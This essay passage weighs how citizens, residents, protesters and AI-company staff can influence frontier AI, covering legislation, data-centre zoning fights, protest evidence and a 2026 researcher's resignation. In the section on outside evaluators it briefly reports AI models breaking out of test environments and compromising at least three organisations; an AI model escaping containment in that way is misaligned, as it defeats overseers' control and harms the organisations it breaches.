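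The margin exaggerates the pressure on each senator. Once the compromise collapsed, the clause was going to lose, and senators had little reason to defend it on the record. The outcome depended on Blackburn and perhaps a few Republican colleagues, so a letter from a Tennessee voter in late June mattered much more than one from a voter whose senators already opposed the clause. Constituents deserve some of the credit, though probably less than the governors and attorneys general, whom voters had also elected.

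Congress held to its decision when the clause's supporters tried to revive the idea in a defence bill later that year. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws, but courts can suspend or overturn them. Campaigners who had won the vote in Congress then had to defend the same laws before judges, which made their win less valuable.

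California's SB 53 is harder to credit to constituents. In 2024, the legislature passed an earlier bill by Wiener, SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm and required them to be able to shut down their models. Polls, some commissioned by the bill's supporters, found that most Californians favoured it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked experts for recommendations, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure and protects whistleblowers.

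Public support was strong before the veto but did not prevent it. By the following year, the text had changed to follow the experts' advice more closely and required much less of the companies, and Anthropic endorsed it. Voters' concern may have kept the subject on the legislature's agenda, but companies and experts seem to have had more influence over the wording. The law still gives outsiders requirements they can try to enforce. Kahn notes that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it in September 2026.

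### The president's signature

The president can also veto a federal bill. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. If Democrats end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House to override a veto. To pass the bill initially, they would need only four Senate Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, which can otherwise delay a bill indefinitely.

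Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, says the veto limits what the new Congress can do, and Trump was resisting calls for a slowdown as recently as September. Hashim is more optimistic. He expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that is stronger than the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, and thinks the election makes Trump more likely to sign it. That forecast is very uncertain because it depends on how Trump, who is unpredictable, reacts to a defeat.

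The veto can greatly change the value of a vote. Suppose the voter who valued a vote at $250 had assumed that Trump would sign any bill that reached him. If there is only a one in four chance that he signs or that Congress overrides him, the vote is worth about $62. The veto protects people who oppose new rules, and it also protects state laws if Congress tries to replace them with a weaker federal law.

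A House majority can use its committees to hold hearings and demand documents and testimony without the president's approval. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said before the election that his party would call the heads of AI companies before Congress if it won the House. Hearings can reveal facts that are later used in a bill or a lawsuit, though they don't bind anyone.

### Routes outside the United States

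Most people who use frontier AI can't vote in American elections, and US law bars foreigners who aren't permanent residents from donating to campaigns. They can still influence the rules American companies must follow when selling to them. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever those companies are based. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

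Those duties exist partly because of elected politicians. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject prominent. France, Germany and Italy then pushed for voluntary codes instead, and the final compromise kept the rules binding but weakened them. A German or French voter could influence the result through both the European Parliament and the national government, which took opposing positions in this case.

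British voters have better odds of deciding a race than Americans do, because constituencies are small. With 45,000 votes cast, an even forecast and a 5-point standard error, one vote has about a 1 in 5,600 chance of deciding the result. But who wins the seat usually matters less, since British MPs nearly always vote with their party. Small constituencies also make it easier to get an MP's attention, and most MPs hold regular sessions where any constituent can speak to them.

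By December 2025, more than 100 members of the British Parliament had backed a call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI, the group behind the campaign, gives constituents a form for writing to their representatives, but its staff also met many of the politicians, so the letters can explain only part of this support. Signing a statement is also much less risky for an MP than voting against their party.

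## Local opposition, protests and petitions

Data centres give residents direct access to decision-makers because each one needs a site, and the people who live in the area usually have some say over what gets built. A planning commission in a farming township may hear from forty people in one evening and then vote, while a member of Congress may hear from thousands about AI in a month.

### How a data centre gets approved

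Large American projects generally need four kinds of approval, though the details vary by state.

| Approval | Who decides | Where residents can act |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | A planning commission advises, then an elected board votes | Hearings, appeals, sometimes a referendum |
| Water | A local utility or a state agency | Comments on permits, requests for limits on use |
| Power | The electricity company and its state regulator, plus a pollution agency if the site burns gas | Comments on permits, complaints about the supply contract |
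| Tax relief | A local board or the state legislature | Public meetings, challenges before a state tax authority |

Residents have their greatest influence over zoning decisions. Developers look for hundreds of adjoining acres near high-voltage lines. This is often farmland, which the local board must rezone before they can build. But by the time the board holds a hearing, a developer may have spent months talking to officials under non-disclosure agreements. Gutierrez (2026) found in *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* that secrecy was the most consistent complaint in the disputes he studied. One person can sometimes break that secrecy. In Indianapolis, a resident's public records request prompted a local reporter to reveal that Google was behind a shell company seeking to build a $1 billion data centre.

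Approval of a project's power supply gets less attention but can cause longer delays. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, Oracle's planned campus depended on its own gas-fired power. The state's environment department received about 7,155 comments on the permits, ordered a public hearing and postponed its decision by three months. Three days earlier, another state office had refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, expect the site to get its first power in 2029, although Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. They attribute the delay to pollution limits and the pipeline as well as organised opposition, so the public comments explain only part of it.

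Withdrawing tax relief is probably the weakest of the four ways to stop a project. Arizona's legislators moved to suspend a sales tax exemption for data centres for three years, which should save the state about $57 million through 2029, according to Xinhua's *Data center backlash tests U.S. AI expansion* (2026). That is a small sum compared with the cost of a single large campus, which can reach $16 billion.

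### How many projects opponents have stopped

The most quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed that quarter. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). These totals combine blocked and delayed projects, so a data center delayed by a few months can count the same as one that is never built.

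Gutierrez's report for Relae, a climate consultancy formerly called Carbon Direct, uses a narrower definition. It covers projects of at least 100 megawatts (enough for nearly 100,000 homes) and smaller ones that developers described as serving AI. He included a project only if public records showed that opposition, rather than something like a missing grid connection, had stopped or stalled it. He found 46 such projects between January 2024 and mid-May 2026. About 30 were stopped. Developers withdrew 20 before a vote, and local bodies formally denied seven and used zoning bans to stop three. Of the rest, 14 were stalled and developers revised three. (The categories add up to 47, so one project probably appears twice.)

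*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae's latest count was 16 projects stopped in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16, denying seven and banning four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. In the earlier set, developers had usually withdrawn before local governments decided.

The dollar values are less reliable than the counts because they come largely from developers' announcements. A developer can announce a $10 billion campus without having a customer, a loan or a grid connection.

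### A vote that held and a vote that didn't

In Pittsylvania County, a poor, rural part of Virginia, a developer called Balico wanted to build a data centre campus and an adjacent 3,500-megawatt gas plant that would have been the second largest in the country. Opponents organised in late 2024, with help from conservation groups, the local NAACP and the Southern Environmental Law Center. Three days before the vote in April 2025, the law centre released a Harvard study that put the health costs of the plant's pollution at $625 million, and residents repeatedly cited it when they testified. Balico asked to withdraw its application. The county's Board of Supervisors refused by 5 votes to 2, then denied the rezoning by 6 to 1.

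The refusal made the win last longer, because Balico lost the chance to reapply early. Google kept that chance in Indianapolis by withdrawing minutes before the decisive council vote, which let it apply again after three months instead of the year required after a denial. No single speaker in Pittsylvania decided the result that night, since three supervisors would have had to switch sides to change it. The people who recruited lawyers and researchers months earlier probably mattered much more.

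Residents of Saline Township, Michigan, also won their vote but still got the data centre. *A Michigan farm town voted down plans* (Goldman, 2026) describes how the developer Related Digital asked the township to rezone 575 acres of farmland for what became an OpenAI and Oracle site. In September 2025 the planning commission rejected the plan and the township board denied it by 4 votes to 1. Two days later the developer and the landowners sued, accusing the township of "exclusionary zoning", which means unreasonably shutting out a legitimate use of land. The accusation was hard to answer because the township had no land zoned for industry.

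The township's budget was about $1 million a year, and its insurer would cover only a limited amount of legal defence. The township clerk said that homeowners could have owed tens of thousands of dollars if the township had fought and lost. Its lawyers also warned that the developer might bypass local zoning by partnering with the University of Michigan. The township settled within weeks. In return, it got about $14 million for farmland, fire departments and local projects, as well as limits on noise, water use and expansion. The money equalled about 14 years of the township's budget but less than 0.1% of the project's $16 billion cost. Construction began in November.

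A formal rezoning could have triggered a referendum, but the settlement let the project go ahead without rezoning. In February 2026 a judge rejected a neighbour's request to join the lawsuit, partly because she had filed too late. The township board later approved a property tax break, and a resident asked the state tax commission to step in, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026). The site will draw about a quarter of the local utility's current peak capacity. Michigan's attorney general has complained that the utility's heavily redacted contracts don't prove its claim that other customers won't pay more (Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026)).

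Saline's residents had a good chance of influencing the board, but the link between the board's decision and the outcome was weak, which reduced V to the value of the settlement. A town can strengthen that link by acting before a developer arrives. If Saline had already zoned some land for data centres, with strict limits on noise and water, the developer would have found it harder to argue that the township excluded data centres. At least 19 Michigan municipalities passed moratoriums (temporary bans) after the Saline project went ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *After a $16 billion Stargate AI data center was built*. *Michigan township rejects data center pitch before talks even begin* (House, 2026) reports that in October 2026, officials south of Lansing told developers to "cease all efforts" days after hearing of a possible project. Other officials still feel unable to refuse, and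 residents who tried to recall officials have struggled to get those recalls on the ballot, according to *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights* (Figueroa Nogueira, 2026).

### Whether blocked capacity moves elsewhere

A resident worried about noise and well water succeeds completely if a project moves to another county, but the move may achieve nothing for somebody who wants AI companies to have less computing power.

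Knuhtsen and colleagues, who work for the research firm SemiAnalysis, think nearly all of the effect of local opposition is offset in the short run. Over six months of growing opposition, their end-of-2026 forecast for North America changed by only about 1% for data centres that the largest cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for rented ones. Most blocked projects had no equipment on order and no grid connection, and developers facing a hostile vote often withdraw and move to places with less opposition. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts to investors and the article also advertises them, but the firm checks construction against satellite images and official filings. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* also reports a small effect: the bans were holding up 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts expected online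 in 2027.

How much of a blocked project's capacity gets built elsewhere depends on what developers are short of. If they are short of electrical transformers, a blocked project gives up its place in a three-to-four-year queue and the next buyer builds sooner, so other projects replace nearly all the lost capacity. If they are short of sites with power, each blocked site reduces the total capacity built. In mid-2026 developers had far more early-stage sites than they could build on, which suggests that other projects replace most blocked capacity for now.

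Local opposition may yet slow the AI buildout. Local governments passed 173 moratoriums in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025 (Davis and Olson's *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (2026)). New York has introduced a statewide one, and governments are increasingly writing restrictions before anyone proposes a project (Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026)). Most projects that fail at the rezoning stage today would have opened in 2028 or later, so a stable forecast for 2026 is weak evidence about the eventual effect of local opposition.

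A resident's leverage can be large compared with a customer's, even if developers build most of the blocked capacity elsewhere. Suppose one organiser raises the chance that a board denies a one-gigawatt campus by 1 percentage point, half of all denials stand, and developers build 90% of the blocked capacity elsewhere. The organiser then removes half a megawatt on average, or one part in 76,000 of the 38 gigawatts expected in 2027. A cancelled subscription removes one part in 208 million of OpenAI's revenue. The figures for the organiser are invented, and organising takes hundreds of hours while cancelling takes two minutes, but the gap is wide enough that quite large errors would not close it.

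Projects that move may also end up near people who are less able to resist. The US Environmental Protection Agency flags communities in the top fifth nationally for their share of low-income residents or people of colour. Four of Gutierrez's 46 projects were in communities flagged for race and two were in communities flagged for income, compared with the roughly nine expected in each group if opposition succeeded equally everywhere. These figures include no comparison with projects that went ahead, so the shortfall may instead reflect developers proposing fewer sites in those communities.

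### Three earlier technology disputes

Opponents of earlier technologies also tried to stop them through public pressure, and three well-known campaigns got much of what they wanted.

| Dispute | Demand | Method | Result | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in Austria, 1978 | Keep the finished Zwentendorf plant closed | Marches, then a national referendum | 50.5% voted against opening it | Ban still in force, and part of the constitution since 1999 |
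| Genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe, from the late 1990s | Keep them out of shops and fields | Pressure on supermarkets, lobbying, destruction of trial crops | Major retailers dropped GM ingredients; the EU approved no new crops from 1998 to 2004 | Farmers still grow very little, but Europe imports GM animal feed |
| The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), 2012 | Drop a US bill against pirate websites | A one-day website blackout, with calls and emails to Congress | Congressional leaders shelved it within two days | The bill never returned, though similar ideas did |

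The Austrian margin was less than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million, so the plant would have opened if 15,000 people had voted the other way. With an even forecast and a 5-point standard error, one vote had about a 1 in 400,000 chance of deciding the result. That is a tenth of the chance in the even House race, but the voter was deciding the policy itself and didn't have to guess what a politician would do. The result reflected opposition to Chancellor Bruno Kreisky as well as to nuclear power, because he had hinted that he might resign if he lost. Austria then built a coal-fired plant nearby, so the vote changed the source of the electricity more than the amount.

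European shoppers who opposed GM food had an easier task than opponents of AI do. The first GM crops mainly helped farmers, so supermarkets could drop them without removing anything customers would miss. A few large chains controlled much of the market, and once one had promised to remove GM ingredients, the others had reason to follow. Chatbots, by contrast, benefit their users directly, and millions would notice if they disappeared. The GM campaign also succeeded in Europe but not worldwide. Most European governments kept their restrictions even after the World Trade Organization ruled in 2006 against the EU's delays in approving crops, but the world's GM farmland grew from under 2 million hectares in 1996 to about 190 million in 2019.

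The protest against SOPA is the best example of a fast concession. On 18 January 2012 the English Wikipedia blacked out its pages for 24 hours, and Google used its home page to gather more than 7 million signatures. In one day, according to the news organisation ProPublica, the number of members of Congress supporting the bill fell from 80 to 65, and the number of known opponents rose from 31 to 101. The timing and the switch in public positions suggest that the protest deserves credit. But the White House had criticised the bill four days earlier, and its sponsor had already agreed to remove a disputed part. The protesters also had the support of some of the world's largest websites, which campaigners against an AI company can't count on.

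All three campaigns targeted something that had not yet begun and still needed approval. That makes them a good comparison for a data centre hearing but a poor one for a demand that companies stop training, because companies can continue without anyone's permission. The three are famous partly because they succeeded, so they can't show how often protest works. In February 2003 millions of people in hundreds of cities marched against invading Iraq, and the invasion still began five weeks later.

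### What makes a protest effective

The best-known claim about protest size is the 3.5% rule. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, examined 323 campaigns to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or win independence, and found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed when at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people.

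The evidence doesn't support treating the figure as a target, as activists often do. In a 2020 update, Chenoweth named two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, and noted that many campaigns had won with fewer people. Large crowds may also be a sign that a government is already collapsing, since joining a protest feels safer once it looks likely to win. Above all, none of these campaigns was trying to change a company's product or a clause in a bill, so a policy campaign may need far fewer people, or may fail even with far more.

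Weather gives a better test of whether turnout itself matters. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement, held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain, which was unrelated to local politics, kept people at home in some places. Where it stayed dry, rallies were larger and Republicans did better in the 2010 midterms. The estimates imply that each extra protester led to between 7 and 14 extra Republican votes, apparently because the rallies turned some attendees into lasting activists. In the formula, nearly all of that effect belongs in s, the signalling term.

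A protest's effect depends on its methods as well as its size. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Wasow found that the Democratic presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent civil rights protests, while violent protests in 1968 probably moved white voters towards the Republicans. In experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that tactics such as blocking roads reduced public support for a movement, although such tactics attract reporters. Yet Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found in 2022 that a radical group can make a moderate one with the same aims more popular by comparison. Police have arrested members of Stop AI for blocking the doors of OpenAI's office. These studies suggest that the blockades may have hurt Stop AI's standing and slightly helped PauseAI, which sticks to legal protest.

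### Marches, hunger strikes and statements about AI

Protests aimed at frontier AI itself have drawn far fewer people than disputes over data centres. In June 2025 about 60 PauseAI supporters held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking its promises on safety reporting. In February 2026 a couple of hundred people marched through the part of London where several AI companies have offices, and a similar number marched between companies in San Francisco the next month. The San Francisco marchers wanted each chief executive to promise to pause if the others did, but none made that promise in response.

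A march of 200 people, about 0.0003% of Britain's population, can't threaten a company's revenue or a politician's seat, so it has to work by getting news coverage or recruiting people who go on to do more. The Tea Party evidence suggests that ten recruits who each spend a year writing to legislators may matter more than the march itself.

The hunger strikes of September 2025 had very few participants but received a great deal of coverage. Guido Reichstadter fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. In London, Michaël Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind and asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that he would stop releasing frontier models if the other companies also stopped. Neither company met the demands. In January 2026, an interviewer in Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined in, and he said he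 thought so. His answer was close to the statement Trazzi wanted, but it did not commit Google DeepMind to anything. It also came four months after the strike, which Hassabis did not credit, and he had long favoured international coordination. The strike may have helped make the question a normal one to ask, but that is a small result given the serious risk to the strikers' health.

Public statements require much less of each participant. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked companies in an open letter to pause training their most powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major company paused. In October 2025 the institute organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and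 the public strongly supports it. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement passed 100,000 signatures within weeks, but the companies kept working towards superintelligence.

A list like this can show a legislator that people who agree on little else agree on AI. Nearly all of that information comes from the famous names, however, and the 90,000th ordinary signature added nothing new. (Letters from AI companies' own staff carry a different kind of weight, because the signatories can refuse to do the work.) The MisAnthropic Statement, from November 2026, is subject to the same test, and it is too recent for anyone to know whether a concession made in response would last.

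Signing a petition gives a citizen more leverage when a rule requires officials to respond once it has enough signatures. On the British Parliament's petitions website, 10,000 signatures get a reply from the government and 100,000 get a petition considered for debate. If a petition seems equally likely to end anywhere between 0 and 200,000 signatures, each signature has a 1 in 200,000 chance of being the one that brings the total to 100,000, and even then a debate is only possible. Under Michigan's zoning law, opponents of a township rezoning can force a binding referendum if they quickly gather signatures equal to 15% of the local vote for governor, or 195 signatures in a township where 1,300 people voted. A Change.org petition against a proposed data centre in Tennessee got more than 500,000 signatures, TechSpot reported, but no law required any official to act on it.

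### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other concerns

Some critics worry that these campaigns do harm even when companies ignore them. They argue that people who hear that AI might kill everyone will stop caring about biased hiring software, lost jobs or false information, which would make it harder to get action on those problems.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits, then measured how worried they were about different risks. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern in every case.

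Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that worrying about one risk makes people worry less about another. But they tested the effect of a few headlines rather than years of news coverage, and they measured public concern rather than how legislators spend their time. Signing a statement about superintelligence probably doesn't make the signer's neighbours care less about a local data centre, but the two campaigns may still compete for a senator's time or to be the subject of a committee's only AI hearing that month.

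## Taking, refusing or leaving a job at an AI company

An AI company's staff can stop working whenever they choose, whereas protesters can only try to keep them from working by blocking the doors. The leading companies have only a few thousand staff, so one engineer supplies a far larger share of what the companies need than one subscriber does. The main limit on an engineer's leverage is that the company can hire somebody else.

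### What a replacement can't make up

In the job market, offset takes the form of replaceability. When an engineer turns down a job, the company's net loss is the difference between what that engineer would have contributed and what the person hired instead contributes.

Suppose 2,000 researchers and engineers contribute equally to a company's progress. If one of them vanished and nobody took over the work, the company would need an extra two-thousandth of a year, a little over four hours, to get as far as it would have in a year. Hiring the next-best candidate removes most of that delay. With invented figures for the gap, this much remains:

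| | Low estimate of the gap | High estimate of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the work the next-best hire would do | 95% | 60% |
| Delay per year from losing an average engineer | 13 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Delay per year from losing one worth ten average engineers | 2 hours 11 minutes | 17.5 hours |

The low estimate applies to jobs that attract hundreds of good applicants, and the high one to the few jobs that require someone who has already managed a very large training run. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth $100 million or more, which would make little sense if the next-best candidate were 95% as good.

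Leaving a job usually delays a company more than refusing an offer does. If a candidate declines, the recruiter calls the runner-up, and the company loses perhaps three weeks of work. If an employee leaves, the post might stay empty for three months, and the successor might work at half speed for another three. Based on the figures above, a refusal causes a one-time delay of about 15 minutes, and a departure causes one of about 1 hour 40 minutes.

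The effect on the whole industry can be smaller still. The next-best hire may come from a rival, which then has a vacancy of its own, or the engineer who refused may accept the rival's offer. Frontier AI as a whole slows down only if somebody with scarce skills stays out of it. (For a person who wants AI built faster, the same figures measure what they would add by joining.)

If the people most worried about a company turn down its job offers, people who worry less will fill the posts. The replacements may write equally good code without sharing those worries. Offset could then be close to 1 for the company's pace but close to 0 for how often someone objects to a risky plan. Much of the argument about whether to work at these companies is about how much those objections are worth.

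### The argument over working there

Access to the most capable models is the strongest reason to join an AI company for safety work. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that the most serious problems may appear only in very capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling AI smarter than people, wrote that he had joined the company because he thought it was "the best place in the world to do this research". Safety researchers at a company can also test a model before its release and argue for holding it back, while outsiders mostly see the model only after release.

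The case for refusing a job starts from how the companies have behaved. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, published a post titled *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, was sending people who worried about AI to jobs at OpenAI. Arnold cited the company's restrictive exit agreements and its failure to provide the computing power it had promised for safety research. 80,000 Hours kept listing some of OpenAI's safety and security jobs.

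Some critics go further and say that well-meaning safety staff can do harm, because their presence makes the company look responsible and their work helps it release stronger models sooner. If they are right, a skilled safety researcher does more harm than a mediocre one, so the likelihood that someone less skilled would take the job instead becomes a reason to refuse it.

People who leave often held the first view and then lost faith in it. Leike quit in May 2024, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had struggled to get computing power. He soon took a similar job at Anthropic, so he had given up on OpenAI but not on doing the work inside an AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance team that spring and did not join a rival, said he was "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly" as AI approached human ability.

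The three camps disagree more about what would happen if careful people stayed away than about the danger. Many at Anthropic believe a less careful company would take the lead. Critics reply that several companies believe this about one another, and that the belief keeps all of them racing. If both are right, which is possible, each company's reasoning makes sense on its own but the combined result is still bad.

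They also disagree about whether safety staff can change decisions. Leike's shortage of computing power suggests that OpenAI's managers could ignore his team when it got in the way. OpenAI's August 2026 training pause is evidence on the other side, since moving resources to safety work requires people who know how to do it. A candidate could ask an employer for an example of a release that its safety team delayed over the product team's objections. If the employer can't name one, the job probably offers more access than influence.

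An employee can also stay and refuse particular tasks. They keep their access, and firing someone for a moral objection would look bad to colleagues. But managers can quietly move the objector to unimportant work and wait. Refusing tasks also suits some jobs badly, since a safety researcher may never receive an assignment that looks obviously wrong to outsiders.

### Working on AI from outside the companies

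Someone with the skills to work at an AI company could instead work for a government, an independent evaluator or a newspaper. These employers usually pay much less, so fewer of the strongest candidates apply, and the gap between a good hire and the next-best candidate may be wider than at an AI company.

Unlike other groups, governments can eventually impose requirements on AI companies. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, some before release, and its staff brief the ministers who write the rules. A technical expert in government may be one of very few people there who can tell whether a company's safety claim is plausible. But an election or a new minister can redirect the work.

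Independent evaluators depend on the companies for access. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had hired METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, to investigate incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken out of their test environments and compromised at least three organisations (Newton, 2026, *The AI safety vibe shift*). An evaluator in that position can see evidence that a regulator may never get, but the company chooses whether to invite the evaluator back.

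Outsiders may have an advantage in politics because they have less commercial interest in AI. When Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private Senate briefing on AI dangers, the speakers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the independent researcher Ajeya Cotra. The schedule included nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

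Journalists can force a company to explain itself without access to its models. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the terms OpenAI imposed on departing employees, and the company dropped them within about a week. Few reporters get a story like that, though, and this one relied on former OpenAI employees who were willing to talk.

People also move between these careers. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and founded the research group that METR grew out of, then joined the US government and later the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. Refusing a company's offer early in a career therefore doesn't rule out influencing that company later.

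### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes much of the thread.

Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He thought that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought nobody else would act responsibly. He wrote that executives choose words that "sound sensible" for the press and express their fear in private. He suggested that the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving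 model capabilities".

Coxon's post went up at 00:04 UTC on 9 September, according to the time X builds into each post's ID number. It was then 5:04 p.m. on Tuesday 8 September in San Francisco, and already 9 September in London. The Associated Press story in PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) gives Tuesday, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, give 9 September. Both dates are correct, depending on the time zone. Newton puts the post on Monday, as does Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

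By 10 September the first post had 159 million views, according to Newton, and paddo recorded 169 million three days later. X counts a view whenever a post appears on somebody's screen, so fewer people than that saw it, and even fewer read all seven posts.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied 83 minutes after the first post. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning AI far more capable than people. His reply drew another 41 million views.

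Later that evening, Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that senior staff worry about this more than junior staff do. He blamed commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors for the companies' decision to carry on. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, a colleague, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Zeteo found many other AI company employees who agreed in their replies.

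These endorsements confirm what people inside the companies believe, which is mostly what Coxon set out to reveal. They are weaker evidence that the belief is true. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, and nobody can measure such a probability. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would have to.

### What changed afterwards

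Attention rose quickly. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg found the reaction faster and more bipartisan than the response to any earlier warning of this kind.

Coxon deserves less credit for the two most concrete developments in Congress. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development before Coxon posted. Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI was reported two days after the post, but it concerned the earlier attack on Hugging Face. A poll released the day after the post found that 68% of likely voters supported the Sanders-Casar bill, according to Common Dreams, but the pollsters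 had probably finished their interviews before Coxon posted.

Polls can't show how much he changed public opinion because pollsters asked different questions. In October 2025, 53% of American adults told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). In a poll of 3,008 registered voters at the start of June 2026, only 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Concern almost certainly didn't halve in those eight months, so the gap must come largely from the wording and the people polled.

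Three weeks after the resignation, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). People can be concerned that something could happen without thinking it likely, so this number doesn't show a rise either. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from when Quinnipiac asked the same question six months earlier, in March.

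The importance voters give AI seems to have followed a similar course. Jain found that 6% of them ranked AI among their top two issues in June, and in October hardly any named it as the single most important one. The questions again differ, but AI did not become an issue on which many people chose a candidate, even after a post with 169 million views.

The companies made no concession clearly traceable to Coxon. Dario Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", but he didn't adopt the temporary ban. The slowdown that he and other chief executives proposed that month would let training continue. OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training earlier because of security incidents.

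So almost all of his leverage so far has come through s, the signalling term. He made it easier for other insiders to speak and harder for politicians to dismiss the subject. That could matter a great deal if Congress passes a law in 2027, though it would be hard to estimate how much he contributed to it.

### How often quitting gets noticed

People have resigned from AI companies with similar warnings for years, and most of them reached a far smaller audience.

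| Person | Employer and date | Main concern | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | Wanted to speak freely about AI risk | A New York Times interview and worldwide coverage |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had lost out to "shiny products" | 6.1 million views |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
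| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | A New York Times guest essay |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | A race to self-improving AI | 169 million views in five days |

Coxon's post accounts for 96% of the views in the table. The three view counts average about 59 million, nearly ten times Leike's count and about 59 times Sharma's. Anyone deciding whether to resign should expect a count much closer to Sharma's than to the average.

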